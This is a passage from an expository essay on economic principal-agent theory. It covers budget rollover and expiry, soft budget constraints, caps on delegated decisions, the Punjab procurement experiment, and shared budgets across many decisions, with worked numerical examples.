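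Now suppose only half of each saved dollar carries over and the other half returns to the principal. To have an extra $25 next year, the agent must save $50. An agent that gets almost no pleasure from waste will save close to $50, so it wastes only about $5, and the principal recovers about $25. Siemroth's main result is that partial rollover can beat full rollover, because the agent saves more when it keeps only part of what it saves.

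The result depends on how much the agent values wasted money. If a wasted dollar is worth a quarter as much to the agent as a dollar that meets a need, the agent saves nothing under half rollover. A dollar saved becomes 50 cents next year, and those 50 cents have only about a one in four chance of meeting a real need, so the agent would rather waste the dollar now. With full rollover, it would still save $25. Siemroth accordingly finds that partial rollover is best when the agent gets little from misuse, and when money and audits are expensive for the principal.

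Audits can also help, but which spending to audit depends on the rollover rule. If the budget expires, Siemroth's principal should audit only spending above some threshold. With a $75 budget and a $50 threshold, an agent that needs $20 spends $50, wasting $30 without being audited, while an agent that needs $60 spends $60 and passes the audit. If the punishment is severe enough, only agents that need the money spend above the threshold, so nobody is ever caught. If rollover already leads agents to save, the principal should audit amounts close to what a saving agent would spend, and can sometimes skip the largest amounts.

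### The case for letting budgets expire

Expiry can also make an agent work harder before any money is left over. In *Use It or Lose It*, Khalil and colleagues model a bureaucrat who cares about the agency's mission and can raise the chance of a low production cost through effort, such as planning purchases early or negotiating with suppliers. If the cost turns out high, some of the budget is no longer worth spending on the mission, and the bureaucrat spends it on things of less value. The bureaucrat works to avoid this outcome. Rollover gives the bureaucrat a second chance at a low cost, which weakens the reason to work hard the first time.

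Let q be the chance of a low cost, and suppose achieving a chance of q takes effort worth $50 × q² to the bureaucrat. Let D be how much better off the bureaucrat is with a low cost than with a high one. When the budget expires, the bureaucrat raises q until the marginal effort, 100q, equals D. With rollover, the bureaucrat gets a second draw with the same odds, and ends up with a high cost only if both draws are high, which happens with probability (1 − q)². The marginal gain from raising q is then 2(1 − q)D.

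| Bureaucrat's gain from a low cost (D) | Budget expires: chance of low cost | Rollover: chance on the first draw | Rollover: chance over both draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40% | 44% | 69% |
| $90 | 90% | 64% | 87% |

Rollover is clearly better for the bureaucrat with little at stake, but the one with $90 at stake reduces effort so much that even two draws succeed less often than one did before. Khalil and colleagues conclude that expiring budgets are best when the bureaucrat is highly motivated or the budget is large. This would be odd in practice, because a legislature would be withholding rollover from the officials it has most reason to trust. The result also depends on effort having a large effect on costs, which nobody has measured in the agencies where the surges occur.

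Governments also let budgets expire because a fixed period makes spending easier to oversee. A 2009 International Monetary Fund report advises strict limits on any rollover.

### Budgets that follow past spending

An agent may also spend its whole budget to avoid a smaller one next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It arises whenever the principal treats this year's spending as evidence of what the agent needs.

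Suppose an agent has a $75 budget and needs only $50 this year. If the principal sets next year's budget to match this year's spending, returning the other $25 cuts next year's budget to $50. According to the table above, that cut raises next year's expected shortfall from $3.13 to $12.50. Each dollar of shortfall counts as three dollars of harm, so the extra harm is about $28, more than the $25 the agent would waste by spending the full budget. So even an agent that shares the principal's values exactly, and would return next year's excess, wastes the money this year. If the cut is permanent, the agent has even more reason to do so.

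The agent can also inflate spending before the principal sets a budget, as British doctors did when a new scheme based their practices' funds on past hospital activity. In both cases the agent changes its spending because the principal is trying to learn from it, so past spending becomes a poor guide to need.

The obvious remedy is to fix budgets several years ahead and ignore what the agent spends in the meantime. Siemroth's extensions suggest that a budget that shrinks over time can even encourage saving, because the agent carries money forward to prepare for leaner years. These cuts do not discourage saving because the principal announces them in advance and the agent's thrift does not cause them. A legislature finds it hard to stick to a fixed budget when it sees an agency with money to spare. Siemroth notes that US politicians tend to treat unspent money as a sign that an agency is not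 doing its job.

### Rescue after the money runs out

A budget limits spending only if the principal refuses to add to it. The economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the situation of state-owned firms under socialism whose losses the state routinely covered. Their managers could overspend without fear of closure, so the official budget did little to restrain them.

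*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows why even a principal that cares only about money may keep paying for a project that loses money. Suppose a project needs $10 to start and turns out to need another $10 to finish, when it will be worth $15. The whole project loses $5. But once the first $10 is spent, finishing the project reduces the principal's loss from $10 to $5, so the principal pays. An agent that knows this and enjoys running projects will start the project. If the agent expected the principal to refuse the second $10, and abandonment would hurt the agent's career, it would not ask for the first.

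When agents expect to be rescued, good projects are also worth less to the principal. Suppose half of all projects are sound, costing $10 and worth $15, and the principal can't tell at the start which ones they are. If it can commit to refusing rescue, only agents with sound projects apply, and the principal gains $5 on each. If it can't, everyone applies, and the $5 loss on each bad project cancels the $5 gain on each sound one.

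A threat to refuse further funding is not credible when carrying it out would cost the principal money. Dewatripont and Maskin propose spreading the funding across lenders too small to pay for both stages. The first lender must then bring in a second, who takes part of the final return, so the first has less reason to monitor the project and raise its value. If weaker monitoring leaves the finished project worth only $9, nobody will pay the second $10, so the agent doesn't start it. But this also blocks worthwhile slow projects, such as one that costs $20 over two stages and would have been worth $25 with proper monitoring.

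The $18 limit in the supplier search has the same weakness. It caps the user's loss at $18 only if the user refuses to top up the budget. An agent that stops at $18 with the answer nearly complete puts the user in the same position as Dewatripont and Maskin's lender, whether or not the agent planned it.

### The same contract for low-cost and high-cost agents

A fixed budget changes the contract a principal should offer the agent it hires. Laffont and Tirole's menu of contracts gives each type of firm different terms, but Immorlica, Wu and Lucier (2024), in *Maximal Procurement under a Budget*, find that a hard limit on payment favours treating efficient agents alike. In their model, the principal can see how much the agent produces but not what production costs, and has no other use for the money. One of their examples is a donor who has pledged a fixed sum to encourage vaccine production.

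In the simplest case, producing x units costs the agent x² dollars if it is the low-cost type and 2x² dollars if it is the high-cost type. Suppose the principal has $1,000. If it asks both types for the same output, it can get at most about 22 units, because the high-cost agent then spends the entire $1,000. The low-cost agent spends $500 and keeps the other $500 as rent.

The principal cannot get more from the low-cost agent by raising its pay, because the budget is already used up. Its only option is to reduce that agent's rent. It does this by asking less of the high-cost agent and paying it less, which makes posing as a high-cost agent less attractive. Starting from equal outputs, getting one extra unit from the low-cost agent means giving up one unit from the high-cost agent. This is worthwhile only if the agent is more likely to be low-cost than high-cost. Otherwise, both types get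 the same contract.

If three in four agents are low-cost, the best contract offers $1,000 for 30 units or $200 for 10, which raises average output from about 22 units to 25. A larger budget scales up the outputs, to 60 or 20 units with $4,000, but the principal would still treat the types alike unless most agents were low-cost.

When costs vary continuously across agents, some group of the most efficient agents always produces the same output and receives the whole budget. If every cost in the range is equally likely and costs scale as they do here, the group includes every agent. The result depends on the limit applying to each payment. If the principal only had to stay within budget on average, it could pay the most efficient agents more, and the group would disappear.

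*Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, by Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée, models a bureaucrat who hires a supplier whose costs only the supplier knows. A funding authority, such as a legislature, gives the bureaucrat a fixed budget because it cannot observe output. The bureaucrat values output plus k times any leftover money, where k lies between 0 and 1. Leftover money pays for the bureaucrat's own priorities, so a low k means the bureaucrat is devoted to the agency's mission.

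One of their numerical examples has a low-cost and a high-cost supplier, equally likely, and a budget of 3.33. Reading the units as thousands of dollars, their formulas give these results:

| Who designs the contract | Output, low-cost supplier | Output, high-cost supplier | Average output | Left over if cost is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucrat with k = 0 | $6,660 | $6,660 | $6,660 | $0 |
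| Bureaucrat with k = 1 | $7,480 | $4,610 | $6,050 | $1,730 |
| Private buyer with no budget limit | $10,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 | Kept by the buyer |

The devoted bureaucrat offers every supplier the same contract and spends the whole budget. The less devoted one asks much less of a high-cost supplier, because this leaves about half the budget for other uses. Compared with the private buyer, both give the low-cost supplier less incentive to produce more.

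The legislature cannot recover leftover money, so it grants a tighter budget than the bureaucrat would choose. Khalil and colleagues show that the legislature prefers devoted bureaucrats, even though they care too little about cost. In the paper's numerical examples, it gives them budgets at least as large as those of less devoted ones. Closer control over spending also lets the legislature safely grant more, because it makes leftover money less useful to the bureaucrat. When suppliers' costs are similar, the bureaucrat may gain from closer control, because the larger budget is worth more than the lost freedom to divert it.

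## Caps on a single decision

A principal can also control an agent without a budget or any reward for good results, only by deciding in advance which actions it may take. Economists call this the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström set out in 1977. The agent knows more than the principal about the circumstances but has a bias, meaning that it would prefer a different action than the principal would in the same circumstances. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024), the principal has to give the agent some freedom to use what it knows, but the agent uses the same freedom to tilt the decision its own way.

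If the principal commits in advance to an action for each report the agent might give of what it has seen, the agent will give whichever report leads to the action it likes best. The principal may as well hand over the list of actions and let the agent choose.

### The best cap in the standard case

Suppose a head office lets a branch manager decide how much to spend repairing a machine. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars. The manager knows θ but wants to spend more, θ + b, because the branch benefits from the better machine and head office pays for it. Head office's loss is the square of the difference between what the manager spends and the right amount, so a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error.

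Without a limit, the manager overspends by b every time, and the expected squared error is b².

Now suppose head office caps the spending at c. The cap binds when θ + b is above c, that is, when θ is above c − b. Raising the cap slightly changes what the manager spends in those cases and no others, so head office wants the cap to equal the average right amount in those cases. The right amounts there are spread evenly between c − b and 1, so their average is (1 + c − b)/2. Setting c equal to this average gives

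c = 1 − b.

With this cap, the manager gets the amount it wants whenever θ is below 1 − 2b, and the squared error is then b². In the remaining cases spending stays at 1 − b while the right amount runs from 1 − 2b to 1, so the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little. These cases add 2b³/3 to the expected squared error, which comes to

(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

The formula holds for b up to 1/2. If head office instead ignores the manager and always spends $500, the expected squared error is 1/12, or 0.083.

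| Manager's bias | Best cap | How often the cap binds | Error without a cap | Error with the best cap | Error if head office always spends $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| $200 | $800 | 40% | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| $300 | $700 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| $400 | $600 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| $500 | $500 | 100% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

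When spending stays below the cap, the manager still overspends by the full amount of the bias. With a bias of $200, the manager spends $500 on a repair that should cost $300, just as they would without a cap. The $800 cap lowers average overspending from $200 to $120, but only by limiting spending on repairs that should cost more than $600. It also leaves only $800 for a machine that needs $1,000 of work.

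A tighter cap restrains the manager more often, but it also underfunds more of the expensive repairs. With a $600 cap, these two effects cancel and the expected squared error is 0.040 again, so head office would do just as well with no cap. If the manager's bias is $500, the best cap always binds, so the manager's knowledge is of no use.

### When a plain cap is the best rule

Head office could permit any set of amounts, for example everything except the range from $400 to $600. Holmström proved that, in the standard case, no such set is better for head office than a plain cap. Ball and Gao review later work on how far this result extends. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) gave an exact condition under which the best set of actions is an unbroken range when losses are squared errors, and Amador and Bagwell (2013) extended the analysis to other kinds of loss.

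A cap is best if the likelihood of each level of need does not fall too quickly as the need rises. Banning a middle range of amounts pushes some managers down to the bottom of the range, where they overspend less, and others up to the top, where they overspend more. If small needs are far more common than slightly larger ones, the ban mostly pushes managers down, and head office gains from it. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao's version of the condition is that the likelihood must fall at a proportional rate slower than 1/b. With a bias of $200, the likelihood can drop by up to about 39 percent for every extra $100 of need, so the condition is fairly easy to meet, and it is even easier to meet with a smaller bias.

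Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example where the condition fails. To apply it to the repairs, suppose the right amount is equally likely to be $400 or $900, and the manager always wants to spend $100 more. Head office should permit only those two amounts. A manager who wants $500 will choose $400, because $900 is further away, and one who wants $1,000 will choose $900, so the manager spends the right amount both times. The best plain cap is $900, which corrects spending on the more expensive repair but leaves spending on the cheaper one $100 too high. Jia shows that a plain cap is still not the best rule when needs only cluster around two amounts.

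A gap in the permitted range can also encourage the agent to investigate. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent does not know the right action at the start and chooses whether to make the effort to find out. Under the standard assumptions, with a bias of at most 1/4, the best rule always bans a range around the action that the agent would choose if it learned nothing. A manager with a bias of $200 who hasn't looked at the machine would like to spend $700, the average need plus the bias. If the rule bans that amount, the manager does worse without looking at the machine, so looking becomes more attractive.

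A principal may therefore prefer a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. When nobody has investigated, an unbiased agent has the same favourite action as the principal, so banning that action hurts the principal too. If the agent is biased, the principal can ban the agent's favourite and keep its own. The effect is small, however. In Ball and Gao's main example, the most useful bias is never above about 0.045, while delegation is worthwhile for biases up to 0.5.

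Many decisions are choices between separate items and have no natural scale. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) studies a firm whose equipment operator knows the quality of each machine on the market but doesn't pay for the machine. The operator's bias toward a machine is therefore its price, which the firm knows. Computing the best list of permitted machines is intractable in general, but the best price cap is easy to find because the firm only has to compare as many caps as there are prices. If the machines' values to the firm are independent of one another, the best price cap gives the firm at least a third of the value that the best list would.

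One third is only a worst-case guarantee, and it compares the cap with the best list, which may itself be poor. Suppose each of ten machines has a one in ten chance of being worth $1,000 to the firm after subtracting its price, and is otherwise worth nothing. Suppose also that the prices are so far apart that the operator always picks the most expensive machine allowed. A firm that could see each machine's quality would gain about $650 on average. With any list it gives the operator, it would gain only $100 on average. The guarantee doesn't hold if the operator has an alternative of uncertain value that the firm can't forbid, such as hiring a machine from elsewhere.

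### Principals who do not know the odds

To choose the $800 cap, head office had to know that every need between $0 and $1,000 was equally likely. Two papers from 2026 examine what it should do when it doesn't know how likely each need is and wants the best guarantee against the worst case.

In Jia's paper, the principal knows only the average. Suppose head office knows that the right amount lies between $0 and $1,000 and averages $500, and that the manager wants to spend $200 more than the right amount. Every fixed cap performs badly under some pattern of needs. A cap of $800 has no effect if every repair should cost exactly $500, because the manager then spends only $700. A cap of $600 does even worse if most repairs should cost $400 and a few should cost $1,000. No fixed cap can guarantee an expected squared error below 0.040, the error with no cap.

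Jia proves that the best rule is to draw the cap at random, tell the manager the result, and let the manager choose any amount up to it. With these numbers, head office should set the cap at $1,000 half the time and at $500 about 4 percent of the time. Otherwise it should draw an amount in between, with higher amounts more likely. The expected squared error then cannot exceed 0.037, whatever the pattern of needs. The random draw protects head office because no single pattern of needs is bad for every cap it might draw. If head office knew how likely each need was, it would gain nothing from a random draw, because the expected result would be an average of the results under the individual caps, and at least one cap must do as well as that average.

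The improvement from 0.040 to 0.037 is small, and Jia concedes that lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. But banks have extended credit lines at random in large field experiments.

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the principal does not even know the average. Fixed rules then perform very poorly. No fixed rule has a better guarantee than letting the agent choose freely if the bias is at most 1/2, or than always choosing 1/2 if the bias is larger.

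In their example, the bias is $500, and either of those rules can leave a squared error of 0.25. Head office can instead set spending at $250 with probability one third, and otherwise let the manager spend anything from $500 to $1,000. The fixed $250 limits the waste when the machine needs nothing, and the wide range lets the manager spend enough when it needs $1,000. The expected squared error is then at most 0.1875, whatever the machine needs.

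The best rule always permits one low default amount, bans a range just above it, and sometimes also permits a higher range whose floor and ceiling head office draws at random. With a bias of $500, the default is $408 and the ban runs up to $592. A manager whose machine needs no repair would like to spend $500. Any amount between $408 and $592 is closer to $500 than the default is, so the manager would choose one of those amounts over the default if head office allowed it. The ban keeps the manager at $408 unless the machine needs enough work to make the higher range attractive. This rule guarantees an error of at most 0.166, a third less than any fixed rule can guarantee.

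Their formula also shows that the gain depends heavily on the size of the bias. With a bias of $200, the guarantee improves only from 0.040 to 0.039, which would hardly justify running a lottery. But He and colleagues show that the same rule remains best even if the principal knows only an upper limit on the bias.

The paper compares its rule with the way companies approve investment. A manager can keep to routine spending or propose a project, and a project that passes review gets a much larger budget. The resemblance is loose, because a company reviews a project on its merits, while the principal in the model approves by lottery.

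### Limits on what a purchaser may offer

So far the agent has chosen a single number. Purchasing officers usually deal with a supplier who also has private information. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) models an organisation that relies on a division to buy goods. The division knows better than the organisation how useful the goods are, but it is too willing to spend. The division offers the supplier a menu of quantities and prices, and the supplier, who alone knows its costs, picks an option from it.

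Thereze and Vaidya show that an organisation can control a division's overspending better by limiting the menus the division may offer than by limiting how much it may buy. For any average quantity, the division and the organisation both want to pay as little as possible, so the division designs its menus well and only buys too much. A quantity limit would interfere with that design. The organisation should instead let the division offer any menu that a division with a lower valuation of the goods would have chosen, up to some maximum valuation.

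For example, suppose a supplier's cost of producing x units is equally likely to be x² or 2x² dollars. The division values each unit at $60, but the organisation values it at $30.

| Rule | Low-cost supplier delivers | High-cost supplier delivers | Organisation's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 units for $1,000 | 10 units for $200 | $0 |
| At most 15 units per order | 15 units for $325 | 10 units for $200 | $112.50 |
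| No menu beyond the one a division valuing units at $30 would offer | 15 units for $250 | 5 units for $50 | $150 |

No quantity limit does better than one of 15 units. The low-cost supplier delivers 15 units under either restriction, but the organisation pays $75 more for them under the quantity limit. Under that limit, the division still offers $200 for 10 units, which the low-cost supplier could produce for $100, so the supplier won't accept a larger order unless it earns at least $100 on it. Under the menu limit, the small order is 5 units for $50. The low-cost supplier could make only $25 on that order, so it accepts a profit of $25 on the large one.

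In this example the organisation could dictate the menu, because it knows both valuations. In Thereze and Vaidya's model, the organisation doesn't know how useful the goods are in a given case, so it sets a maximum and lets the division choose within that limit.

Checking whole menus may be impractical, since the organisation often sees only the final contract. Thereze and Vaidya show that it can sometimes get the same result by publishing a maximum price for each quantity and letting the division offer anything at or below those prices. This works if higher-cost suppliers are more common than lower-cost ones. If they aren't, a division that wants to buy more may drop the medium-sized orders from its menu. Some suppliers would then switch to larger orders and others to smaller ones, and the average quantity would rise if there were enough low-cost suppliers.

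### Splitting one purchase into several

The effect of a cap on each decision also depends on what counts as one decision. A branch manager who wants to spend $1,200 under an $800 cap can order two repairs at $600 each. If splitting is easy, the cap has no effect, and head office's expected squared error rises from 0.029 back to 0.040.

Splitting takes some trouble, though, and the managers with the most reason to do it are those whose machines need the most work. Splitting by these managers does head office little additional harm. A machine that needs $1,000 of work gets $800 under the cap and $1,200 with a split order, and both are wrong by $200. If only managers with needs above $900 split their orders, the error rises from 0.029 to 0.031. Splitting does more harm when a machine needs about $800, because the cap already gives the manager the right amount.

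Public procurement has many such limits, because officials usually have more freedom over contracts below a certain value. An official who wants that freedom has a reason to split a large order into contracts that each fall below the threshold. An official can also get under the threshold by trimming a contract or understating its expected value, so a cluster of contract values just below it would not by itself prove splitting. All three methods would give the official more freedom over the contract.

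Procurement rules commonly forbid splitting a purchase to stay under a cap, and require officials to add related purchases together. If head office adopted such a rule, it would be limiting several decisions jointly and would have to decide which repairs are related.

### Procurement officers in Punjab

In a large bureaucracy, limits may take resources to enforce, and the person who checks a purchase is another agent, who may not want what the principal wants. The theory assumes that neither problem exists. In *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to test what happens when a government moves authority from the checkers to the buyers. Their sample was 600 procurement officers in 26 districts.

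The officers bought everyday goods such as paper and pens for public offices, and a government monitor had to approve their purchases before payment. The experiment randomly assigned officers to receive more autonomy, bonuses for good value, both, or neither. Officers with more autonomy received cash they could spend on small purchases without advance approval. They also got a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand, so a monitor could no longer hold up a purchase by asking for more.

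Autonomy alone lowered prices by 9 percent without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Bonuses had little effect overall but helped where the monitor did not cause delays. This pattern suggests that many officers already knew how to buy more cheaply but could not do so while waiting for approval, which bonuses did not speed up.

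In the repair example, giving the manager more freedom could only increase overspending. In Punjab, giving officers more freedom reduced what the government paid, so the monitors must have been costing the government more than they saved. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a policy summary of the study, concludes that checks before purchase are probably doing more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. An experiment in one province can't establish that for many places. Standard goods also suit audits especially well, because an auditor can compare the price of a ream of paper across hundreds of offices, which is much harder with a bridge or a consultant's report. The officers' freedom was also limited, since they could spend without approval only up to the amount of cash they held.

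## One budget shared across many decisions

Suppose the branch manager has ten machines to repair and would like to overspend by $200 on each. A separate cap on each repair restrains the manager only when a machine is expensive to repair. If head office fixes one total for all ten repairs, the manager can't overspend on every machine, because an extra $200 for one has to come from the others. Wanting the same extra amount for each machine also gives the manager no reason to favor one over another, so the manager and head office both prefer to give more to the machines that need more.

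### Why the bias drops out

Let θ again be the right amount for a repair, a the amount the manager spends and b the manager's bias. The manager's loss on one repair is (a − θ − b)², which expands to

(a − θ)² − 2ba + terms that do not depend on a.

The first term is head office's own loss. Added up over all the repairs, the second term is −2b times total spending. Once head office fixes the total, the manager can't change that term, so the manager does best by minimizing head office's loss. This is true for any b, including a negative b, which describes a manager who wants to spend too little. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) uses its title phrase for any rule under which every possible agent acts as though it had the principal's preferences.

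The total itself may still be wrong. Suppose there are N repairs, each need is independently and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the manager sees all the needs before spending anything. Head office sets the total at N/2, which is what the repairs should cost on average. The manager then gives each machine its right amount plus a correction that is the same for all of them:

a = θ + (1/2 − average need).

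Every repair is therefore off by the difference between 1/2 and the average need. A single need has a variance of 1/12, and the average of N independent needs has a variance of 1/(12N), so the expected squared error per repair is 1/(12N).

Under a shared total, the error is 0.042 with two repairs, 0.028 with three and 0.008 with ten. When the bias is $200, the error is 0.040 under free choice and 0.029 under the best separate cap. The error under a shared total doesn't depend on the bias, so imposing one on a manager with a small bias is worthwhile only when there are many repairs.

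| Manager's bias | Error with the best separate caps | Repairs needed for a shared total to do better |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.002 | 36 |
| $100 | 0.009 | 10 |
| $200 | 0.029 | 3 |
| $300 | 0.054 | 2 |
| $400 | 0.075 | 2 |

When the other machines are all expensive, the formula sometimes assigns a negative amount to a machine that needs nothing. With three repairs, ruling out negative spending raises the expected error by less than 1 percent.

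### Fixing the total or only capping it

Frankel's principal knows how likely each need is but doesn't know the size or direction of the agent's bias. The principal judges each rule by how well it would work with the worst agent the principal might face. A fixed total is the best rule by this standard if the agent's bias is the same for every decision and might be arbitrarily large.

If a rule left the agent some choice over the total, an agent with an enormous upward bias would push the total as high as the rule allowed, whatever the needs were. The principal would then learn nothing about the needs from the total, and would do at least as well by fixing it in advance. The principal can safely leave the division to the agent, because every agent divides any given total as the principal would.

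If head office knows that the manager wants to spend exactly $200 too much on each machine, it does better to set a ceiling on the total than to fix it. For two repairs, the best ceiling is about $1,240, which gives an expected squared error of 0.026, compared with 0.042 for a fixed total of $1,000. Unlike the agents who spent every dollar of an expiring budget, this manager leaves money unspent when both machines are cheap to repair, because the manager also loses by spending more than $200 above the right amount. With ten repairs, the average need is seldom low enough for the manager to stay below the ceiling, so both rules give an error of about 0.008.

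Frankel (2016), in *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, treats a shared ceiling as the extension of an ordinary cap to several decisions. It can be the best rule when the agent's bias is constant, for example if the needs are independent and follow the same normal distribution (a bell curve). Other kinds of bias require a cap with a different shape, but the right cap still brings the principal close to the ideal result when there are many independent decisions.

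### Repairs that arrive one at a time

So far the manager has seen every machine before spending anything. If the machines break down one after another, the manager has to commit money to the first without knowing what the rest will need. Suppose there are two repairs and a total of $1,000. The first repair needs $800, which is $300 above average, and the manager splits the difference by spending $650, leaving $350. If the second repair also needs $800, it is $450 short.

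The manager still does what head office would do with the same information, but the information is worse. In Frankel's example the error per repair is 0.063 with two repairs and 0.051 with three. Carrying his calculation further gives

(1/(12N)) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

| Repairs | Error, all needs known at the start | Error, needs arrive one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
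| 5 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

With a bias of $200, the shared total now does better than free choice only when there are at least five repairs, and better than separate caps only when there are at least eight. These figures again allow negative amounts, which matter more here because the last repair gets whatever is left of the total after the earlier ones.

### Agents with favourites

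A shared total works so well in these examples because the manager wants to overspend by the same amount on every machine. Suppose instead that five of the ten machines are in the manager's own workshop, and the manager wants to spend $400 too much on each of those and the right amount on the other five. The average bias is still $200, and the fixed total removes it. But the manager now shifts money from the other five to the workshop machines. Apart from the usual correction, the manager spends $200 too much on each workshop machine and $200 too little on each of the others.

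The expected squared error is 0.048, of which 0.040 comes from favouritism and 0.008 from the total being wrong. Without any limit it would be 0.080, so fixing the total still helps, but adding more machines reduces only the 0.008 part. If the manager wants to spend $200 too much on half the machines and $200 too little on the other half, a fixed total doesn't restrain the manager at all.

Head office can correct the rule if it knows where the bias lies. When the bias differs between machines, the troublesome term in the manager's loss is −2 times the sum of each machine's amount multiplied by its bias. Head office should therefore fix a weighted total, in which a dollar spent on a machine with twice the bias counts twice. In the workshop example, the five machines outside the workshop get a weight of zero, so head office fixes total spending on the five inside at $2,500 and lets the manager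 spend freely on the rest. The error falls from 0.048 to 0.008.

Head office needs to know only the ratios between the biases, because doubling all of them doesn't change the weights. Even the ratios are hard to learn, since a manager's favourites may be personal. If head office could identify them, it might prefer to have somebody else make the decision.

Frankel shows that if both sides care twice as much about one decision as about the others, the principal should give it twice the weight in the total.

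### Agents who even things out or exaggerate

Frankel's running example is a school that lets a teacher assign grades as long as the class average is 3.0. This rule stops a teacher who is merely generous from inflating grades, but it doesn't stop a teacher from giving every student a B, or from giving too many A's and too many D's, since both can meet the average.

A manager who wants to spend $500 on every machine, whatever its condition, also meets the $5,000 total for ten repairs exactly. The expected squared error is 0.083, the same as if head office had never consulted the manager. If a manager responds to differences in need, but only half as strongly as head office would like, the error is 0.027 under the same total, more than three times the error with a manager who has a constant bias.

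For such agents, Frankel's remedy is to fix the spread of the amounts as well as their sum. Suppose the manager's ideal amount is cθ + d, where c measures how strongly the manager responds to need and d is a constant. The manager's loss on one repair, (a − cθ − d)², expands to

a² − 2caθ − 2da + terms that do not depend on a.

If head office fixes both the sum of the amounts and the sum of their squares, the manager can affect only the middle term. Every manager with a positive c then wants to maximize the sum of a × θ, as head office does. A school would do this by fixing both the average and the variance of the grades.

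When the principal knows only that the agent wants more for cases that need more, it should list one amount for each decision and let the agent assign the amounts to cases. For three repairs, head office would list $250, $500 and $750, which are the average values of the smallest, middle and largest of three random needs. If a manager had given $750 to one machine and $250 to a needier one, swapping the amounts would benefit both the manager and head office, so the manager ranks the machines honestly. Firms do something similar when they set a $50,000 bonus for the best employee in a group and $40,000 for the next best. A firm that instead gives a supervisor $150,000 to divide among the staff is using a shared total.

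In exchange for this protection, head office accepts an expected squared error of 1/(6(N + 1)) under a ranking of N repairs, which is 0.042 with three repairs and 0.015 with ten. With a $200 bias and three repairs, head office would do slightly better by letting the manager spend freely. A principal should use a ranking only if it seriously doubts that the bias is constant.

A ranking also requires the agent to see all the cases first. When cases arrive one at a time, the agent can instead assign each one an amount from a list, using each amount once. Frankel calls this a sequential quota. With two repairs, the best list is $375 and $625. These amounts are closer together than in a ranking because the manager has to choose the first without knowing what the second machine will need. The principal and agent must also agree on how a known case compares with an unknown one. Suppose a supervisor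 has one large bonus and one small one, and the first employee is middling. Both the supervisor and the firm would rank a good employee above a middling one, but they may disagree about whether to save the large bonus for an employee nobody has evaluated yet. Frankel shows that this disagreement disappears if both sides have squared-error losses in the need, as they do throughout the repair example.

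None of these rules stops the manager from favouring a particular machine by ranking it first or giving it the largest amount on the list.

### Linking the claims of several agents

The same idea works when several agents compete for something. For example, two branches might share one repair technician, who can visit only one of them each week. Each branch has an urgent repair worth $1,000 half of the time and a routine one worth $200 otherwise, and only the branch knows which. If head office sends the technician to whichever branch claims to have an urgent repair, both will claim one every week, and head office can do no better than choosing at random. The average visit is then worth $600. If the branches told the truth, it would be worth $800, because at least one of them has an urgent repair three weeks out of four.

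Head office could ask each branch to submit its claims for the next 100 weeks together and allow exactly 50 of them to be urgent. A branch then gains nothing by exaggerating in general, because its 50 urgent claims are worth most in the weeks when the repair really is urgent. A branch with 53 urgent weeks has to describe three of them as routine. On average, though, only about four claims in a hundred will be false for this reason, and the share shrinks as the number of weeks grows.

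Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved a general version of this result. They link many independent copies of a decision and require each agent's reports to match the known frequencies of the preferences. Agents then do best by being as truthful as this requirement allows, and the losses from private information become negligible as the number of copies grows. Agents don't have to pay one another, the principal doesn't have to compare their gains, and groups of agents can't profit by coordinating their reports. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that one of the original bounds on untruthful reports was too tight, but that the theorem holds with a looser bound under which the fraction of lies still vanishes.

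Frankel extends the result to a single agent whose preferences the principal doesn't know. Both versions depend on many independent decisions with known odds. If one branch's machines are older and break down more often, a limit of 50 urgent claims forces that branch to understate its needs for as long as the rule lasts.

### Separate caps inside a shared total

Organisations often limit spending by category as well as in total. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocations in a Multidimensional World*, explains why a principal may want category caps when the total is a ceiling, even if the agent divides any given total correctly and a cap can only distort that division.

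Galperti studies an agent who disagrees with the principal about only one use of the money. A manager might divide a promotion budget among products just as the owner would, but care too little about research. The owner can limit total promotion spending to leave money for research. This limit constrains the manager when every product needs promotion, but when only one does, the manager can overspend on promotion and still stay below the limit.

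A simplified version with two products shows how the best rule changes with the bias. Suppose each product independently needs either $1,000 of promotion or none, with equal odds, and whatever the manager doesn't spend goes to research. The owner's loss is again the squared error.

If the manager wants to spend $100 too much on each product, the best ceiling on the total is $2,000. The manager then spends the right amounts when both products need promotion, but spends $100 too much on each when only one does ($1,100 and $100). Adding a cap of $1,000 per product prevents the overspending on the product that needs promotion without making any other decision worse, and reduces the owner's expected loss by a third.

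If the manager wants to spend $600 too much on each product, the owner should cut the total to $1,000. When only one product needs promotion, the manager then gives it the whole $1,000, exactly as the owner would. A cap above $1,000 would have no effect, and one below $1,000 would take money from the product that needs it.

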